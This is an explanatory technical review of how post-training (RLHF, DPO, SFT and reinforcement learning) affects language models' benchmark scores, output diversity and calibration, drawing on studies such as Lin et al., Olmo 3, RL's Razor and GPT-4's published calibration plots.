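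The closest recent relative of PPO-ptx appears to be in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report, describes a joint reinforcement-learning stage, and an online primer, *kimi K2*, says this stage includes a "PTX loss" to preserve knowledge from pretraining. Maxim AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a vendor's article on the follow-up model, describes the added material as high-quality supervised data. If both secondary accounts are right, Moonshot kept OpenAI's extra term but replaced random web text with selected examples. Kimi K2's rewards come from programs that check some answers and from the model's own ranking of others, so it is not evidence about human feedback.

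## Do newer models still lose benchmark performance?

Post-training mostly raises recent models' scores on the tests that developers report. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports one model's scores after each post-training stage, and most of them rose. But the team did not test reading comprehension or translation after post-training, the skills on which InstructGPT lost the most. An older experiment tracked those skills in a small model during preference training.

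### How the losses build up

Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on Anthropic's human-preference data. As the reward rose, the model's scores on French–English translation and reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) kept falling. Its accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. These changes are relative to the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Lin and colleagues treat this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills when it learns new ones. Preference training changes whichever parameters raise the reward, and the reward doesn't fall when translation gets worse. Preference training probably also makes it easier for the model to use what it knows, while the forgetting builds up more slowly, which would explain the early rise in common-sense accuracy. If so, a developer using the same data and method could report a gain in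 common-sense accuracy after stopping early or a loss after training for longer.

The team then compared ways to limit the damage:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight of the ten training rounds
- penalising changes to the parameters
- training only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA)
- penalising changes to the model's output probabilities
- averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF

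Each method can be applied more or less strongly, which produces a curve of benchmark score against reward. All of them reduced the loss in benchmark scores but also lowered the reward. Averaging usually kept the highest benchmark scores for a given reward.

### Averaging the weights

If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before RLHF and $\theta$ for those afterwards, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

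with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This needs no further training, so a developer can train one model and then try as many values of $\alpha$ as they like. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2, which they say reduced the tax without hurting alignment. Read literally, the formula makes that model four-fifths pre-RLHF. It would be surprising if so small a step kept all of the reward, so they may have counted $\alpha$ from the other end in some of their results.

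They argue that averaging the two models works because the models rely on partly different features of the text, and an average can draw on both sets. This helps most where the old and new tasks need similar features, which is more likely in the early layers, where a network represents things like word meaning. Their mathematical argument covers a much simpler one-layer classifier, but an experiment supports the explanation. They divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

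That result led to a layer-wise variant, in which each of the three blocks has its own $\alpha$ and the mean $\alpha$ stays fixed. The method chooses the three values that make about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model most likely. It uses no benchmark data, which matters because a rival method that Lin and colleagues tuned on reading comprehension did poorly on common sense. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading scores, which they attributed to overfitting.

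They also applied the variant to two public 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO. For Zephyr-7B-β, reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93, translation from 36.55 to 37.23 and common sense from 66.34 to 66.55. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the gains were 1.30, 0.62 and 0.1 points. These gains are small, and without scores from before DPO we can't tell how much of the tax the variant recovered. Zephyr-7B-β's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts with an AI judge, also rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. That could easily be noise, since Ettinger and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores for the same model vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

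### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 along with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The Think version writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its developers began with SFT on about 2.25 million examples containing reasoning written by other AI models. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers chosen for their contrast in quality. These preference pairs came from models, not human votes. The last stage was reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a program can check the result. Olmo 3.1 is the same 32-billion-parameter model after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 750.

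| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RL (Olmo 3) | Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: MMLU | about 77 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Knowledge: PopQA | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Reading: DROP | 80.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Reading: SQuAD | 94.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Mathematics: MATH | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
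| Instructions: IFEval | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Instructions: IFBench | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

(A dash means that the main results give no score. The base MMLU figure is the mean of four subject groups.)

DPO raised 14 of the 17 scores that the developers report for this model. MMLU fell by 0.1, which is well within the noise. The other two falls were on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model obeys exact instructions, such as a word limit. Both scores also fell in the 7-billion-parameter model, by 2.0 and 1.7 points, so DPO probably did cause these falls. A likely reason is that the preference pairs favoured the generally better answer, which can still break a word limit. Reinforcement learning, which included tasks of this kind with automatic checks, more than made up the loss.

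DPO hurt the smaller model slightly more, lowering six of its 17 scores, including MATH, which fell from 94.4 to 92.4. But after reinforcement learning, all 17 scores were above their SFT values.

The clearest loss in the larger model came from reinforcement learning. Its score on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things, rose by 3.9 points after DPO and then fell by 6.1 by the end of the longer run. Repeated tests of the same model vary by only about 0.2 points. The model probably didn't forget this many facts. DPO is unlikely to have taught it many new ones, so the earlier rise probably came from a change in how it answers. PopQA gives credit when the expected answer appears anywhere in the response, which favours a model that guesses freely or mentions several candidates. The later fall may be a reversal of that change. The score on MMLU, a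 broader test of knowledge, rose by 1.2 points over the same period.

The AlpacaEval score followed a similar pattern, rising from 69.1 to 78.6 after DPO and falling back to 69.1 by the end of the longer run. This is the reverse of the usual alignment tax, because training for correct answers erased the gain in chat quality from preference training.

Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought larger improvements after DPO, a form of preference training, than directly after SFT. If that holds for other models, a developer who skipped preference training to avoid losing benchmark performance could end up with a model that reasons less well.

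### Why the base model's scores don't settle it

The table doesn't fairly measure how post-training changed the MATH score, which more than doubled, because the base model was tested differently. Its scores come from a separate test suite designed for base models. For the later stages, the developers gave no solved examples in the prompt, let the model write up to 32,768 tokens, and removed the reasoning before scoring the answer. A format change this large can hide a loss or create an apparent gain.

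SFT has also changed since InstructGPT, whose 13,000 prompts mostly showed GPT-3 what a helpful answer looks like. Olmo 3's SFT data includes more than 750,000 mathematics examples from a single source, so it teaches mathematics as well as behaviour. A rise on MATH therefore doesn't show that learning to be an assistant causes no loss in performance. The added subject training may more than make up for any loss, but only in the subjects it covers.

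Smaller trials by the same team give a better idea of how one kind of data affects scores. They started with an earlier Olmo model and 100,000 reasoning examples, then added up to 100,000 examples of a single type. Adding examples of precise instruction following raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 and MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1. HumanEval, the Python test, fell from 35.4 to 25.0, a drop equal to 17 of its 164 problems. But a second Python test, MBPP, fell by only 0.8 points, so the model had probably not become much worse at programming in general.

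The missing reading scores are a more serious gap. DROP and SQuAD results are reported only for the base model, and the post-training suite has no translation test either. Olmo 3's results would look much the same whether or not preference training still caused losses like InstructGPT's. Running the old tests on the public checkpoints would show whether it does.

Training unrelated to alignment can also improve one ability while weakening another. Before any post-training, the developers trained the 32-billion-parameter base model to handle longer documents, and its average on three mathematics tests fell from 69.7 to 61.4. This 8.3-point drop is larger than any that DPO caused on the reported tests for either Think model.

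### When preference training goes too far

Olmo 3's small losses also depend on carefully chosen settings. *GroupDPO* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, after SFT, with a variant of DPO that compares eight answers at a time. In one run, the model averaged 38.2 on six mathematics tests after 200 steps but scored zero on all six after 1,139 steps.

If a model's score on MATH500 falls from 74% to zero, it has almost certainly stopped producing usable answers rather than forgotten mathematics. DPO can cause this because its loss depends on the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected answers. That gap can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. The lost probability then goes to text that nobody has compared.

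Adding a term that directly raises the likelihood of answers in the training data prevented the collapse. With the same $\beta$ of 2, the average fell from 50.6 after 500 steps to 46.5 at the end. With a $\beta$ of 10, it fell only from 51.2 to 50.4. The true declines may be smaller, because the earlier checkpoints come from a different step in almost every run and seem to have been picked for their high scores. The term resembles the one in PPO-ptx, but it appears to use preferred answers, whereas OpenAI used pretraining text.

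### Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

If reinforcement learning damages old skills less than SFT does, that would help explain why recent models keep their scores. *RL's Razor* compares the two methods directly by training copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through post-training, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each subject, some copies were trained with SFT and others with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and used no human preferences or KL penalty. The models were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval.

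They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged. SFT lowered them, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. In the chemistry experiment, SFT models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off as the 3-billion-parameter model.

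The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Rewarding every correct answer equally would ideally remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio of A to B, giving 75% A and 25% B. SFT on demonstrations that all use wording B would give 100% B. Both models would always be right, but the SFT model would have changed much more, with a KL divergence from the original model of $\log(1/0.1)\approx2.30$, compared with $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ for the reinforcement learning model.

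A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the size of the parameter change accounted for only 34 to 58%, depending on how it was measured.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could affect forgetting: the model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. To separate these effects, the researchers added one method that uses only the model's own correct answers and another, SimPO, that uses right and wrong answers written by other models. The model forgot little whenever it trained on its own answers, with or without wrong ones, but with SimPO it forgot about as much as with SFT. The choice of algorithm isn't decisive either, because a model trained with SFT on answers from a reinforcement-learning model forgot no more than that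 model had.

SimPO is closely related to DPO, so the result suggests that training with DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers doesn't especially protect a model against forgetting. The effect of PPO-based RLHF is harder to predict, since InstructGPT lost points even though it trained on its own answers. A plausible reason is that a learned reward model can nearly always give some other answer a slightly higher score, so the pressure to change continues. When a program checks the answers, that pressure stops once the model is reliably right.

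Reinforcement learning may also remove a model's rare correct answers while preserving its usual performance, a loss that an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares SFT with verifiable-reward RL on the same mathematics model and data. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the RL model solved 40.81% with one attempt per problem, against 36.03% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.91% and the RL model only 55.15%. RL reduced the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none.

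Running reinforcement learning after SFT does not repair everything that SFT damaged, either. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports on Qwen models that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning on problems like those in training, but it only partly restored the scores that SFT had lowered on other kinds of problem.

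### What closed developers publish

Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish scores for the base model and the finished one under the same conditions. OpenAI's 2023 exam comparison for GPT-4 is an exception, but it covers only multiple-choice questions. Even models with public weights can be hard to study. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, says that most successful models come with limited information about their training data, code or methods. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Olmo 3 is compared with, without its base model, so outsiders can't measure how post-training changed its benchmark scores.

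## Why does optimising for preferences make a model's probabilities more extreme?

If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that fully optimises the usual preference-training objective will give the preferred answer far more than 60% of the time, and about 98% of the time at a common setting of the KL penalty. This happens even if the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly, because the objective gives a higher reward to the more popular answer and only the weak KL penalty keeps the model from always giving it.

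### The optimum of the training objective

DPO relies on an exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, and the proof is short. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO's formula for the reward is this equation rearranged, with $\beta\log Z$ as the quantity that depends only on the prompt. Put that formula into the objective, and the reference model cancels:

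$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The model in training, $\pi$, appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof.

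Rewards therefore affect probabilities exponentially. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### From a 60% preference to a 98% probability

To connect rewards with people we need the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which the reward model's loss already assumes. It says that a share $p=\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The gap between the two rewards is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum becomes

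$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first, so the odds of preference are 1.5. With $\beta=1$, the trained model also gives the first answer 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first answer 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same relation in the form $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$ and gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1.

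The table below shows the probability of the preferred answer for three levels of agreement, again with equal starting probabilities. InstructGPT used the smallest $\beta$ shown.

| People who prefer it | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply this to two synonyms that a reader likes about equally, and argue that the optimal model would use one of them nearly all the time. How often depends on $\beta$. If readers prefer one synonym 52% of the time, the optimal model uses it 98.2% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.02, but only 69% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. An exact tie doesn't change the original odds.

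The two-answer case also makes the effect look stronger than it is when many answers are acceptable. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to tell any of 100 jokes, and 60% of people prefer one particular joke to each of the other 99, which are equally good. Training raises the preferred joke's probability from 1% to about 37% at $\beta=0.1$, and to almost 100% at $\beta=0.02$.

### How this affects calibration and diversity

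Suppose a model answers two-option questions, always assigns 60% probability to its first choice, and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer that first choice. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal odds for the first choice are $1.5\times1.5^{10}$, or about 86 to 1. The model still makes the same first choices and gets 60% of them right, but its confidence is now 99%.

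The same exponent causes the loss of diversity. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes before training, and 60% of people prefer the first. After training, ten separate requests would all return the same joke less than 1% of the time at $\beta=1$, but 84% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

Pretraining doesn't have this effect, because it uses log loss. If a phrase continues with word A in 60% of documents and with word B in the rest, a model that gives A probability $q$ has an average loss of

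$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q).$$

The average log loss is lowest at $q=0.6$, where it is 0.67. At $q=0.98$ it is 1.58, because the loss is large each time B turns up. Log loss is therefore minimised when the model matches the frequencies. Average reward, by contrast, is $q\,r(A)+(1-q)\,r(B)$, which is linear in $q$, so if A's reward is even slightly higher, the best $q$ is 1. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51% majority, where the optimal model without a penalty would never give the answer that the other 49% prefer.

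### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both attribute this concentration of probability to the KL penalty. That seems odd at first, since removing the penalty makes the concentration complete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. This seems the better explanation.

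There is still a fair complaint about the penalty. It combines two things, as one can see by writing it out:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability more widely. The other term favours answers that the reference model was already likely to give. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta$, so developers who raise $\beta$ to get more variety also hold the model closer to the reference. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limits how far they can raise $\beta$, because the reference is less well aligned with what people want.

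*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to conclude the opposite, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. But that probability could be as low as one in a billion, in which case users would almost never see the answer.

### Preference collapse

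Xiao and colleagues ask when the optimal model exactly reproduces the reward model's preferences, so that an answer preferred by 60% of people gets a probability of 60%. They show that, with two answers, the ordinary objective does this when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. If the reference model gives the preferred answer only 10%, the optimal model at $\beta=1$ gives it 14%, not 60%.

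In the extreme case, called "preference collapse", the reference model gives one of the two answers almost no probability, and so does the trained model, whatever people prefer. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family (f-divergences) does not help. This argument assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution and that training finds the best one. The problem arises even with an accurate reward model, so better preference data would not fix it.

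Preference collapse is a different problem from the sharpening in the table, but a small $\beta$ can turn one into the other. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives it a probability of 10%, training raises that probability to 14% at $\beta=1$ and to 87% at $\beta=0.1$. The two answers are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.18, and the majority's choice is the more likely one only below that value.

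Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are really so lopsided by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is because the answers differ in length, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If so, the result is weak evidence about minority opinions, because a long answer can be far less likely than a short one that expresses the same view. Showing that a model disregards an opinion would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers that express it.

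### Is collapse built into the objective?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive from the same optimum that if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. With a reward difference of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, the strength Anthropic used in 2022, the better answer is about $10^{43}$ times as likely.

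But if two answers have equal rewards, their relative probability stays the same as under the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. This matters most for verifiable-reward RL, where every correct answer typically earns 1, so training can't make a rare correct answer more common relative to the usual one. The result also holds for the forward KL penalty, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

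Both results assume that training reaches the global optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also use "collapse" more broadly than most of the literature does. They count an objective as diverse only if its optimum gives every high-reward answer a high probability. By that standard, a model that keeps a 90–10 split between two correct answers has collapsed, even though training didn't sharpen the split.

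One of their experiments shows more collapse than the theory predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. At the optimum, the two numbers should keep their original ratio. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most of these produced 1, which the starting model already favoured. The others presumably settled on 2, which the optimum can't explain, because it is the same for every run with the same $\beta$. Training must have amplified chance differences, probably because the model learns only from answers it samples, so a number that comes up less often also gets less reinforcement.

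*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) fits those runs better, attributing the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence that RL minimises. In the derivation above, the distance from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$ is an average over the model's own answers, which makes it a "reverse" KL. Suppose the target gives two answers 50% each and the model only ever writes one of them. The reverse KL is then $\log 2$, or 0.69, so it penalises the model only slightly for missing half the target. The forward KL, which averages over the target's answers, is infinite.

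GX-Chen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently flexible model would match the target distribution under either divergence, so the choice of target matters more than the choice of divergence. This is true at the optimum, but the choice of divergence can still matter when training stops before reaching it.

### Do annotators favour typical text?

Training preserves the model's original odds between two answers that get equal rewards, but equally good answers may not get equal rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that annotators have a "typicality bias". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found that annotators tend to favour the answer to which a base model gives a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would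 learn the bias too, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

The effect on the optimum is easy to work out. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality $u(y)$ plus a small bonus for typical text, $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, with the reference model standing in for the base model. Then

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

For two answers of equal quality, the optimised model's odds are now the reference odds raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the power is 2 and a 60–40 split becomes 69–31. With $\beta=0.01$, the power is 11 and the split becomes 99–1. A bias too small to notice in a single comparison could therefore remove most of the variety among equally good answers.

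Matching answers on correctness rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that annotators prefer likely text because it is more accurate. Likely text may still be clearer or better organised, and an annotator who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. The model would lose variety either way, but some of the loss would then result from its answers improving.

### How closely does real training follow the formula?

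Each exact training step moves the model towards the optimum, because the gradient of the objective is also the gradient of the distance to $\pi^*$. But developers stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on human preferences at several values of $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 should raise the odds of every preference to the tenth power, yet the entropy of the model's outputs fell only from 1.05 to 0.92. In OPT-1.3B it did not fall (1.84 and 1.85).

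GX-Chen and colleagues also found a mild effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. With GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The formula is better evidence for the direction of the pressure than for the size of the change, which has to be found by measuring diversity at each training stage.

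Errors in the reward model can strengthen or weaken the effect. If its scores are twice as far apart as people's preferences justify, training has the same optimum as it would with an accurate reward model and half the $\beta$. Reward models can easily become overconfident in this way. A given pair of answers typically gets one vote, so the winner has 100% of the votes, and the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. DPO has the same problem because it uses the same kind of loss. Xiao and colleagues suggest treating $\beta$ as a correction for badly scaled rewards, in which case a value other than 1 need not distort preferences.

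Some sharpening is also desirable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in Anthropic's preference data and note that much of it is probably random error. If 40% of raters carelessly choose the wrong answer to a factual question, a model that gives the right one 98% of the time has improved on them, much as a majority vote would. But if 40% of people really prefer the second of two jokes, a model that chooses the first 98% of the time misrepresents their preferences. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two cases identically because it depends only on how many people chose each answer.

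Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward, but Lanchantin and colleagues list it among the methods that tend to make a model's probabilities more extreme. Log loss trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, so if the demonstrations all come from a few writers with similar habits, a model that learns them correctly will have a narrow range of outputs. Repeated passes over the data, like the 16 in InstructGPT's SFT, can make the probabilities more extreme still, because an answer that is the only demonstration for its prompt has a frequency of 100%. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can also leave a model's outputs more varied than its training data, depending on the model and the dataset. The effect of SFT depends largely on what the model imitates, whereas preference training has a built-in pressure towards extreme probabilities.

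## How far did calibration fall in GPT-4, and which training stage is to blame?

GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration much worse. OpenAI published calibration plots for the base model and the finished one but not for the SFT model in between, so the plots can't show which stage caused the decline. Two later studies of smaller models attribute the loss of calibration to different stages, one to SFT and the other to DPO. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, but neither study trained models on human preferences.

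### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins of equal width, as several earlier studies did.

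Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 answers with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 22 of the second (55%). Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so a model underconfident by the same amounts would have the same ECE.

A calibration plot does show the direction. It has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The model in the example would have points at (0.90, 0.75) and (0.60, 0.55), both below the diagonal. The plot usually leaves out how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

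A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For example, a model that assigns 70% to every answer and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) therefore also reports how well confidence separates the two.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, treating the probability the model gave to each answer letter, A to D, as its confidence in that option. The base model's confidence generally matched how often it was right. In the caption to the second plot, OpenAI writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The values usually quoted from the two plots are an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

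The ECE of 0.074 covers all four options for each question, not just the one the model would choose, which can make overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter a probability of 99% and is right 85% of the time. Counting only the chosen answers, its ECE is 0.14. Each of the other three letters gets a probability of about 0.3% and is right 5% of the time, a gap of less than 5 points, so the ECE averaged over all four options is only 0.07.

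The same halving happens whenever a model is equally overconfident on every four-option question. If so, 0.074 would mean that GPT-4 was about 15 points overconfident on its chosen answers. Its base model scored 86.4% on MMLU as a whole, so GPT-4 would have had to assign nearly 100% probability to its chosen answer on almost every question. This conversion is rough, because the overconfidence surely varied between questions and the subset may have been harder than the full test.

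The plot counts all four options for each question. Their probabilities add up to about 100% and exactly one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25%. If the model is overconfident in the options it gives high probabilities, it must be underconfident in some of those it gives low probabilities.

The plots don't cover open-ended answers, which have no single answer letter whose probability can be measured. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports an ECE of 0.282 for GPT-4 when it writes short biographies, with 71.84% accuracy. That ECE equals the error rate, as it would if every claim were treated as certain. The figure therefore probably reflects GPT-4's habit of stating claims without hedging, and it doesn't measure the probabilities the model gave them.

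*Just Ask for Calibration* found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities. A user who asks GPT-4 how sure it is may therefore get a more reliable answer than the MMLU plot suggests.

Some later OpenAI models also give extreme probabilities. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, GPT-4o had a confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. These figures suggest that the probabilities became no less extreme after GPT-4, but they don't measure miscalibration, because full confidence is well calibrated when the answers are right.

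### Released GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

GPT-4's calibration was still far better than GPT-3.5's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. When GPT-4 was about 96% confident, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

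GPT-3.5's confidence was almost useless for predicting whether its answers to these questions were right. Its overall accuracy was 49% to 59%, depending on the exam and the prompt, and it did no better than that when its confidence was very high. GPT-4 got 84% to 87% right overall, so its 93% accuracy at high confidence was clearly above its average.

Part of GPT-4's advantage comes from answering more medical questions correctly, which leaves less room for overconfidence. A model that is right 55% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 45 points, but one that is right 86% of the time by at most 14. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but their comparison can't establish this because the two models probably also differed in post-training.

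The medical comparison doesn't contradict OpenAI's plots, because both models in it had been through post-training. It measures progress from one product to the next, not the effect of post-training on a single model. Nori and colleagues also had access to GPT-4's base model, but they compared it with the released version only on accuracy.

The base GPT-4 model was more accurate than the released model, typically by 3 to 5 points. On a set of four-option US medical questions, with five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 86.10% and the released model 81.38%. There was no such loss on the exams OpenAI ran, where the average was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. Even on the medical questions, accuracy fell by less than 5 points, so most of a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy would have to come from higher confidence.

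### The case against supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes the same three training steps that were used for InstructGPT. One of them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so SFT could have caused some of the change in calibration shown in the plots. Zhu and colleagues tested the stages separately and concluded that SFT was the stage that harmed calibration.

The researchers started with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned copies of it on two datasets. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions and answers, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks. The other dataset contained 11,000 exchanges from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and answered requests. The researchers cut the datasets to the same size when comparing them.

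They measured calibration with three tests. In the first, the model predicted the next token at a random point in ordinary text. In the second, it predicted the first token of a name in text from Wikipedia. The third was MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt. In each test, they compared the probability the model gave its predictions with how often those predictions were right.

SFT generally made calibration worse on all three tests, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, and the damage usually grew over the three passes through the data. On MMLU, the first pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, but later passes made it worse.

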